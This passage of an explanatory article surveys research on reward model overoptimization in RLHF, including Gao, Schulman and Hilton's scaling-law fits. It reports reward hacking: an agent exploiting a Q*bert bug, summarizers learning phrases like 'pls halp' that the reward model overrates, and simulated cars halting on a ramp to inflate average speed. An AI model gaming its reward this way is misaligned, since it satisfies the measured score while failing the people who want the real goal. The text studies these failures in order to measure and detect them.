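The spreadsheet has columns for descriptions, videos, sources and credits, but none for the amount of optimization or for performance on the true objective. In one entry, an agent found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert. Lehman and colleagues report that the exploit raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The score measures the proxy, and it doesn't show whether the agent had been getting better at the intended game before it found the bug, or how much training it took to find it.

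## What had been measured before the 2022 scaling-law paper?

Researchers who trained language models with RLHF had to decide how strongly to optimize a policy for a high score. To do this, they needed to know the amount of optimization and the performance on the true objective, both of which Krakovna's spreadsheet left out. They therefore started to measure overoptimization about two years before anyone fitted a curve to it.

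### Summaries that people liked less

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Labellers compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which summary they would prefer. People preferred the summaries of a fairly small RLHF policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

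Stiennon and colleagues then asked how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how far each policy moved from the starting policy. Halving the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05, for instance, increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labellers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted and then declined, until higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings.

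The printed summaries from a policy about 250 nats from its start still give the rough gist of each post, but all of them contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a run of three question marks, and most end with "pls halp" or something similar. The reward model apparently scored this style highly, although no labeller would have asked for it.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared proxies by using best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 draws (6.6 nats), to optimize three reward models and ROUGE, an older automatic metric that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner for ROUGE, and at a much lower level. On ordinary summaries, ROUGE had agreed with labellers about 58% of the time, and the reward models 66% to 71%. The proxy that tracked the goal less closely therefore failed earlier. This fits Garrabrant's advice to look for proxies that correlate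 better with the goal, though most people choosing a metric would have expected the same result without a taxonomy.

Stiennon and colleagues cited earlier cases of the problem from work on robotics and from a 2017 summarization paper, in which Romain Paulus and colleagues noted that optimizing ROUGE does not reliably improve quality. The Paulus paper came out some months before Garrabrant's post.

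### Reward models in place of human judges

Collecting human judgements for the summarization project took thousands of hours, and labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Later projects therefore checked their reward model with a second one that the policy had not been optimized against.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, studied a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. Because human evaluation was noisy and expensive, they trained a "validation" reward model on a separate part of their data. It predicted people's preferences well for best-of-n, but they considered it reliable only when the model being evaluated had not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

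Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made the check more systematic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then optimized policies against one model and used the other only for scoring. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

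A gap between the two scores shows that the proxy score has become too high, but the true objective may still be rising when the gap opens. The held-out model can also make the same errors as the training model, since both learned from the same kind of data. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this and called the experiments inconclusive. They regarded repeated human comparisons at several points during training as the rigorous test, but considered it slow and expensive.

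They also found a regularity. For much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy had to move four times as far in KL to gain twice as much reward. Their explanation considers a small change of size δ in the policy:

1. The KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative. It therefore has a minimum there, and near a minimum it grows in proportion to δ².
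2. The starting policy has not been optimized for reward, so there is no reason for it to sit at a peak or a trough of the reward. A small change therefore alters the reward in proportion to δ.
3. If KL grows as δ² and reward grows as δ, reward grows as √KL.

Bai and colleagues took the fit as a sign that most RLHF training stays within the range where this approximation holds, and guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL. But the reward in this relation is the proxy's score, so the relation describes how quickly the proxy rises and contains nothing that would make the true objective fall. √KL was still a convenient horizontal axis, and Gao and colleagues later wrote their own curves in terms of it.

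### More capable agents and sudden drops

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a stronger algorithm would find loopholes that a weaker one misses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (ICLR 2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested a similar claim by varying how capable an agent was and measuring what happened to the true reward.

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments. In one, the agent drives some of the cars on a road shared with human-like drivers. In another, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and in the fourth it plays the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they defined a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, and trained agents on the proxy alone. They needed no human judges because a program could compute the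 true reward.

They sorted their nine proxies into three classes. A *misweighting* proxy includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. An *ontological* proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A *scope* proxy measures over too small an area or period.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Class | True reward fell? | Sudden drop? |
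|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
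| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly at some size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a *phase transition*.

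The clearest example involves cars merging onto a highway, with average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rose because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but average commuting time rose too, because the stopped cars never got anywhere. Someone extrapolating from the smaller networks' results would have had no warning of this change.

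True reward fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies, but with three of the four ontological proxies and the single scope proxy. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Pan and colleagues built the proxies themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The results in the table also depend on how one measures capability. When Pan and colleagues varied training time instead of network size in Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as happens in overoptimization, although the table marks this type of case as harmless.

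Some of the falls in true reward depend on how that reward is defined. In the glucose environment, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged this from the point of view of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the safer treatment cost more overall, though a doctor might reasonably call it a success.

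The failures occurred even with proxies that weren't obviously bad. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they checked. In most environments the two were positively correlated, even where the true reward fell, and only the merging case had a negative correlation. The correlation was weaker in fully trained agents than in agents at the start of training.

Because sudden drops come without warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must decide whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. Their simple detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable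 one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the COVID task. Another scored 88% on the COVID task but 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. These detectors can also flag a policy that is much better than the trusted one, because it too will act differently.

Pan and colleagues cite neither Krakovna's list nor the Goodhart taxonomy. They cite a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the idea that better-trained agents are more likely to overfit their objectives. They also cite the summarization results, the gridworlds that Krakovna helped design, a formal paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and the paper that introduced quantilizers, which are the basis of Garrabrant's remedy for extremal Goodhart. Their results support what Krakovna and colleagues had argued, at least for five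 proxies, but Pan and colleagues did not derive the experiment from that argument or from the taxonomy.

### Measuring the true objective from a small sample

In April 2022, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao published *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post explaining how to track the true objective under best-of-n sampling. The post opens with Strathern's wording of the law and then treats it as something to estimate. Best-of-n sampling suits this because its KL divergence can be calculated from n alone, so only the average true score has to be measured. Hilton and Gao published the scaling-law paper with John Schulman that October.

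The obvious way to measure that average is to run best-of-n many times, judge each winner, and start again for every value of n. Hilton and Gao describe a method that reuses the same responses, which Nakano and colleagues had worked out for WebGPT. It starts with N responses to a prompt, where N is at least as large as n, ranked by the proxy from worst (1) to best (N). One then considers every possible group of n responses from this pool. The response with rank k wins a group when the other n − 1 members all come from the k − 1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is

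average true score under best-of-n ≈ Σ [C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × (true score of response k), summed over k from n to N.

Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have true scores of 1, 4, 6 and 3. The response with the highest proxy score is therefore not the best one. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The second response has the higher proxy score in one pair, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate is (4 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 3)/6 ≈ 4.2. The same four true scores give an estimate for every n up to 4.

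| n | KL divergence (nats) | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.0 |

In this invented example, the true score rises and then falls. The last estimate uses only one response, so in practice N has to be much larger than n, and researchers average over many prompts.

In Hilton and Gao's real example, WebGPT, the gains were still large at best-of-64, the strongest setting in Nakano and colleagues' main evaluations. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. But 64 draws amount to only 3.2 nats. OpenAI typically used reinforcement learning to go further, and in settings such as summarization it could reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws per prompt to reach 10 nats.

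### The missing curve

The figure of 10 nats was a rule of thumb. Stiennon and colleagues' two final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and labellers still preferred both to human-written summaries. Those policies might have been better still at 10 nats, or the newer reward models might have moved the peak. To settle this, researchers needed a formula relating the position of the peak to the size of the reward model or the amount of its training data, and nobody had one.

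Fitting such a formula would have taken tens of thousands of human comparisons. Distinguishing a 52% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons, so ten points on a single curve would take about 25,000, more than the 21,500 that Nakano and colleagues collected for their entire project. A study of how the peak moves would also need a new curve for every reward model. Gao and colleagues gave the expense of collecting human comparisons as the reason researchers had often observed overoptimization but had not carefully measured it.

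## What did the 2022 paper on reward model overoptimization find?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could evaluate the true objective as often as they liked. They measured how the true score changes as a policy is optimized harder against a proxy. They fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning, and measured how the coefficients depend on the proxy's size. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2023.

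### How the experiment worked

The setting came from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI had trained earlier in 2022 to follow written instructions. The prompts covered a broad range of language tasks. The policies and reward models all started as GPT-3 models of various sizes.

1. Gao and colleagues trained a starting policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, to imitate responses that people had written.
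2. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, and fixed it as the gold reward.
3. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10,000 for testing.
4. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones did little better than chance, so Gao and colleagues left them out.
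5. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.
6. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model, at many levels of optimization.

In step 5, the gold model affected the policy only through the comparisons it had labelled, as human labellers do in ordinary RLHF.

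Reward model scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy's average 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means responses score half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

These labels are more consistent than human ones. The gold model always picked the response it scored higher, however close the scores were, whereas human labellers often disagree about which response is better. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, so that either response could be preferred when the scores were close, but this gave noisier results.

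### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Bai and colleagues had already argued that reward should at first grow in proportion to d. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, because the KL divergence grows with the square of that number.

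The fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are coefficients estimated from the data, separately for each method. Both curves start at 0, rise, and then fall.

Since d² is the KL divergence, the best-of-n curve can also be written α√KL − β·KL. The loss term grows faster than the gain term, so it eventually overtakes it. The reinforcement learning curve has log d in place of d inside the brackets, and log d grows much more slowly than d, so the penalty builds up more gradually. In this curve, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d is zero.

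The peak of each curve is the point where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point the expression in brackets equals β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd.

(The caption on the paper's chart of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is where the best-of-n peak lies, not how high it is.)

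The following examples use invented coefficients to show how these formulas work. For best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.8 when d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 draws per prompt. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 (about 20 nats).

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
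|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 20 | – | 0.90 |
| 50 | – | 0.77 |
| 100 | – | 0.39 |
| 150 | – | −0.01 |

The best-of-n column stops at 10 nats because going further would take too many draws. If it continued, the gold reward would return to 0 at 16 nats. The best-of-n curve always returns to 0 at twice the value of d where it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to 0 at e ≈ 2.7 times the value of d where it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

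The position of the peak is much more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because β appears inside an exponential. If β falls by a tenth in both examples, from 0.20 to 0.18, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 4.9, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 nats to 35. The heights of the peaks change less, to 0.89 for best-of-n and 1.07 for reinforcement learning. So a small error in estimating β could make a forecast of when to stop reinforcement learning badly wrong, even if the forecast of the best achievable score is fairly close.

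### How the methods compare

In the real data too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n. Lambert puts it at about ten times as much in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same difference in 2020. When a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy had the same average proxy score, human labellers rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO policy was further from its starting point.

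Gao and colleagues therefore also plotted the gold score directly against the proxy score, without using KL divergence. The two methods then looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. The comparison suggests that much of the difference between the two formulas comes from how each method uses up KL divergence, and less from how each one exploits the proxy.

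### How well the formulas were tested

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying out different ones on their data rather than deriving them from a theory. A formula chosen this way will fit the data it was chosen on, so the useful test is how well it fits new data.

Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on data they collected after choosing it. They settled on the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared the results with the extended curve. They call this a true advance prediction and report that it was accurate. The formula would have been contradicted if the gold reward had levelled off beyond 6 nats or fallen much faster than the curve. But the test extended the range only modestly, since the sixtyfold increase in n raised d from about 2.4 to 3.2. They also show the agreement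 on a chart and do not give a figure for the error.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues say in the conference version that they chose it after seeing the entire data set. They then estimated α and β from the lower KL divergences only and checked the fitted formula against the higher ones. This tests whether data from the lower KL divergences can determine the two coefficients, but it doesn't independently test the shape of the curve, which they already knew.

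The reinforcement learning formula must also be wrong near the starting point. As d approaches 0, log d goes to minus infinity, so the slope becomes infinite. With the invented coefficients above, the formula predicts that reinforcement learning beats best-of-n below about 0.09 nats. Bai and colleagues' argument about small policy changes implies a finite slope, and Gao and colleagues agree that an ideal formula would have one.

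They tried two alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope, but the curve predicted the gold reward substantially less well at higher KL divergences. The other was d(α − βd^γ), which adds a third coefficient, γ. The best fits had small values of γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the formula becomes nearly the same as the one they had chosen. The best-of-n curve belongs to the same family, with γ = 1. The two methods therefore differ in how quickly the loss builds up, and the logarithm is a convenient approximation for when it builds up very slowly.

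The proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores. Under both methods they seemed to eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, as Bai and colleagues had found, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly because they curve slightly. Formulas fitted at low KL divergences also underestimated the proxy scores at higher ones. This is a practical limitation because developers who train on human preferences can see the proxy score throughout training but can rarely afford to measure the true objective. They would need a good model of both scores to predict the gap between them.

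### Larger proxies and more comparisons

To study the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, they could use a single value of α for every proxy, so only β depended on size. The changes were approximately logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameters shifted a coefficient by roughly the same amount.

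In both methods, β fell as the proxy grew. With α fixed, a smaller β makes the gold reward peak later and higher under reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the same pattern in the paper's main chart, where the gold reward under reinforcement learning falls later and much less sharply for large proxies than for small ones.

The fitted trends let Gao and colleagues predict the highest gold score that a proxy of a given size would allow, which nobody had been able to do before. The predictions apply only to their setup and rely on trends over a thousandfold range of sizes. If β kept declining logarithmically, it would reach zero at some finite size, after which the gold score curve would never turn down, so the trend probably cannot continue indefinitely.

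Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. For reinforcement learning, they did this with a 12-million-parameter proxy; for best-of-n, they tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap with a law in which performance depends jointly on the number of comparisons and the KL divergence.

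Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their *validation loss* stayed close to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss of a model that always answers 50–50. This loss is lower when a reward model gives a higher probability to the correct choice in comparisons it hasn't seen.

| Training data | Passes through the data | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
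| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The proxies needed more varied data rather than more training updates. When Gao and colleagues trained them on the same comparisons four times, the gold score after optimization did not change. Using four times as many different comparisons for the same number of updates raised it substantially. Even with 8,000 comparisons, the proxies stayed close to chance, with a loss equivalent to giving the correct choice a probability of about 52%.

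Past the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as the data increased. Surprisingly, they didn't pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, even though larger models often learn more from the same number of examples. Gao and colleagues wrote in the 2022 version that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and that their particular setup might have caused it. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is therefore not a reliable guide to how many to collect in other experiments.

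The researchers also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more training data. The results only weakly supported this. If it is true, developers could use validation loss to judge how hard they can safely optimize against a reward model, without having to run the optimization first.

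### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The researchers had expected it to overoptimize faster, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's errors more. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

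This does not fit easily with Krakovna and colleagues' argument that stronger algorithms find loopholes that weaker ones miss. In five of the nine cases Pan and colleagues studied, the true reward fell as the agent's network grew, which supports that argument. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of at least 100, while Gao and colleagues used two policies that differed in size by a factor of five. Pan and colleagues also compared agents at the end of training, without controlling for how far each had moved. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, which would hide any tendency of larger policies to move further, but their larger policy moved less after the same number of steps.

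They suggest one explanation, based on work that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. On that view, a larger policy models what people write more accurately but does not optimize the reward any more strongly. In a forum summary of the paper, Gao calls the evidence very preliminary and limits the finding to the scales they tested. Testing two sizes is enough to show that a larger policy need not overoptimize sooner, but not to establish a trend.

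### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, but in one set they tried penalties of several strengths, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Stronger penalties made training settle at a lower KL divergence, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty. They therefore describe the penalty as having the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run early.

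At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the proxy than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were no higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Someone who watched only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty made optimization more efficient.

A reader of Gao and colleagues' forum post pointed out that if a penalized policy and one that stopped early get different proxy scores, they must be different policies, even though their gold scores are equal, and asked what explained this. Gao had no firm answer, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that something odd happens during the extra steps.

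PPO itself discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version, which indirectly slows the growth of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This effect seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues do not know why.

Gao and coauthors were less confident in the KL penalty result than in their others, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. Gao reported in the forum discussion that the result had also appeared in other environments, but that some other training settings did not produce it. Lambert still calls the KL penalty the main way to control overoptimization in practice. A penalty that works like early stopping can keep a policy from going far past the peak, but it does not raise the peak, and developers still have to choose a strength that stops the policy at the right place.

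### What the gold reward leaves out

Gao and colleagues present one prompt from their best-of-n experiments in detail, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had 12 million.

| Responses drawn (n) | Response chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
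| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as candidates are added, because the chosen response is always the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rises, falls and then rises again. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to averages over many prompts. Individual prompts are much less regular, so the formulas cannot predict what will happen to a particular response.

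The gold score is also wrong by most people's standards. The answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model gives a slightly higher score to a long-winded sentence about potholes that damage vehicles. In the experiment, moving from the sponge answer to the pothole answer counts as an improvement in the true objective, though a person would probably call it overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to human preferences, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. The proxies shared the gold model's architecture and learned from its labels. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate the same kind of response, the policy can exploit that error and the gold score will still go up. The conference version therefore adds that this method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse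 as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

Some of the decline in β with proxy size could have occurred because larger proxies were better at reproducing the gold model's judgements, including the mistaken ones. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. A larger reward model trained on human comparisons would not have this advantage. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a real gain in robustness. That would require human judgements of the optimized responses, which the experiment was designed to avoid.

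The results also come from a single environment, although Gao and colleagues mention seeing visually similar curves with WebGPT. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Even if the gold model agreed perfectly with the human labellers, the experiment would leave out another source of error, because labellers do not always choose what they really want. They may prefer an answer that only looks right, as the person judging the simulated hand did when it hovered between the object and the camera. In the forum discussion, Gao separated three gaps in RLHF. The reward model may not capture its training data accurately, it may be less reliable on responses unlike that data, and the data may not reflect what people intended.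 The synthetic design covers the first two. Gao concedes in the forum summary that the third "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of specifying the right objective.

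## Did the four categories predict any of the measurements?

Of the four categories, only regressional Goodhart gave a prediction that could be tested against the 2022 data, and the data contradicted it. Gao and colleagues compare their curves with the taxonomy in a short discussion after the results. They derive a formula for regressional Goodhart and link extremal Goodhart to a coefficient they had already fitted, but they do not connect causal or adversarial Goodhart to any number. They keep only the regressional discussion in the 2023 conference version and give no reason for dropping the rest.

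### The regressional identity

Let X be the gold reward of a response and Z the proxy's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and that X follows a bell curve. Suppose also that Z either follows a bell curve or never strays far from its average. Write m and b for the averages of X and Z, and σ² and τ² for their variances. Then, among responses with proxy score c,

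expected gold reward = m + s(c − m − b), with s = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The multiplier s is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward. When the noise is bounded, there is also a small error term.

If both averages are zero, the expected gold reward is s times the proxy score. For a proxy score of 4, that is 2 when signal and noise have equal variance and 3 when the noise has a third of the signal's variance.

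For normally distributed X and Z, the proof uses the standard result that the best prediction of X from X + Z is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Since Z is independent of X, that covariance is σ², the variance of X.

The proof for bounded noise uses the shape of the bell curve near c and assumes both averages are zero. Above the average, the curve slopes down, so a score of c more often comes from a slightly lower X with positive noise than from a slightly higher X with negative noise. Among responses that score c, the noise averages about cτ²/σ², so their expected gold reward is about c(1 − τ²/σ²). For small noise, this is almost the same as cσ²/(σ² + τ²).

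The multiplier is always positive, so the expected gold reward must rise whenever the proxy score rises. Best-of-n selects only on the proxy score, so drawing more responses raises the winning proxy score and should keep raising the gold reward. In the experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates their assumptions or other kinds of Goodhart effect are also present.

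Their fits to the proxy scores also suggest that noise was not the only problem. If it were, the gold curve would be a scaled-down copy of the proxy curve, with both coefficients smaller. But in their best-of-n fits, the loss coefficient β was much lower for the proxy scores than for the gold scores. They were less confident in the proxy fits than in the gold ones.

Noise of a different shape could explain a fall in gold reward without any other mechanism. For example, suppose the gold reward X has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is always close to either +3 or −3. A proxy score of −1 then almost certainly means noise of about −3 and a gold reward of about 2, while a proxy score of +1 almost certainly means noise of about +3 and a gold reward of about −2. The gold reward falls between these two proxy scores, even though the noise is bounded and independent, and rises again at higher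 ones. Heavy-tailed noise could also explain a fall.

In 2017, before the data existed, Garrabrant gave a rise followed by a fall as the sign of extremal rather than regressional Goodhart. The result shows that this test can rule out noise as an explanation, at least when the noise meets the assumptions. It does not refute his taxonomy, because he never claimed that noise would be the only problem with a learned reward.

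### Does α measure the noise?

Gao and colleagues also use the identity to interpret α, the coefficient of the rising part of their curves. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. If noise accounts for a fixed share of every proxy gain, the gold reward should also grow in proportion to d, but less steeply. They therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

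Someone could test this reading in advance. The scores of ordinary responses from the starting policy show how much of the proxy's variance is signal, and that share can be used to predict how α should compare with the proxy's slope. Gao and colleagues don't report this comparison, and one of their findings fits the reading poorly. In reinforcement learning, they could use a single α for every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. If larger proxies agree better with the gold model on ordinary responses, they contain less noise, and α should have risen with proxy size.

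The reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), also has a problem. Its α is the gold reward at d = 1, and where that point lies depends on the unit used for KL divergence. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The share of the gain lost to noise is then 50%. Measuring the same KL divergence in bits instead of nats keeps the form of the formula but changes the share to 46%. A real property of the noise would not depend on the unit. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem.

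A reader of the forum post raised a similar doubt in general terms and saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that noise satisfying the assumptions of their proof can be cleanly separated, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

### Extremal Goodhart and the falling part of the curve

Gao and colleagues describe extremal Goodhart as the reward model failing on responses unlike its training data. As the policy moves away from that data, the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens. They expect this to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward and to account for most of the β term. On this view, β is smaller for larger proxies because larger reward models are more robust.

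They made this assignment after fitting the curves, and it is hard to think of a curve that would have counted against it. If the gold reward had levelled off, β would have been small, and they could have said there was little extremal Goodhart. The extremal category also doesn't determine the shape of the decline. It includes Garrabrant's own examples, which range from a return to the starting average to a drop far below it, and the fitted curves, which fall without limit.

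Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two extremal cases, which give slightly more specific predictions. In their simple model, regime change would put a step in the curve, while model insufficiency would make the relationship fail gradually. The smooth curves measured in 2022 look more like model insufficiency, but averaging over many prompts would also smooth out steps that occur at different points.

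The explanation adds one prediction to the category's name. If the gold reward falls because the reward model lacks training data in the new region, collecting comparisons there should delay the fall.

### Training in repeated rounds

Developers often collect such comparisons. After optimizing for a while, they have people compare responses from the current policy, train a new reward model on the results, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies for this procedure. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

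gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together. Compared with a single round, iteration adds βd log k and does not change the α term. In their forum summary, Gao and colleagues state this as a prediction that iteration will reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

With the invented coefficients used above, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 0.90, at a distance of about 4.5. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 2.1. If each of the four ran to its own peak instead, each would add as much as the first, for a total of 3.6. At a fixed total distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount of reward, with no upper limit. That can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become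 short enough.

The prediction about regressional Goodhart is weaker than it looks because it assumes a constant α. A new reward model trained on more comparisons could well be less noisy than the old one.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. They did not fit the formula, but their results are relevant to both of its assumptions.

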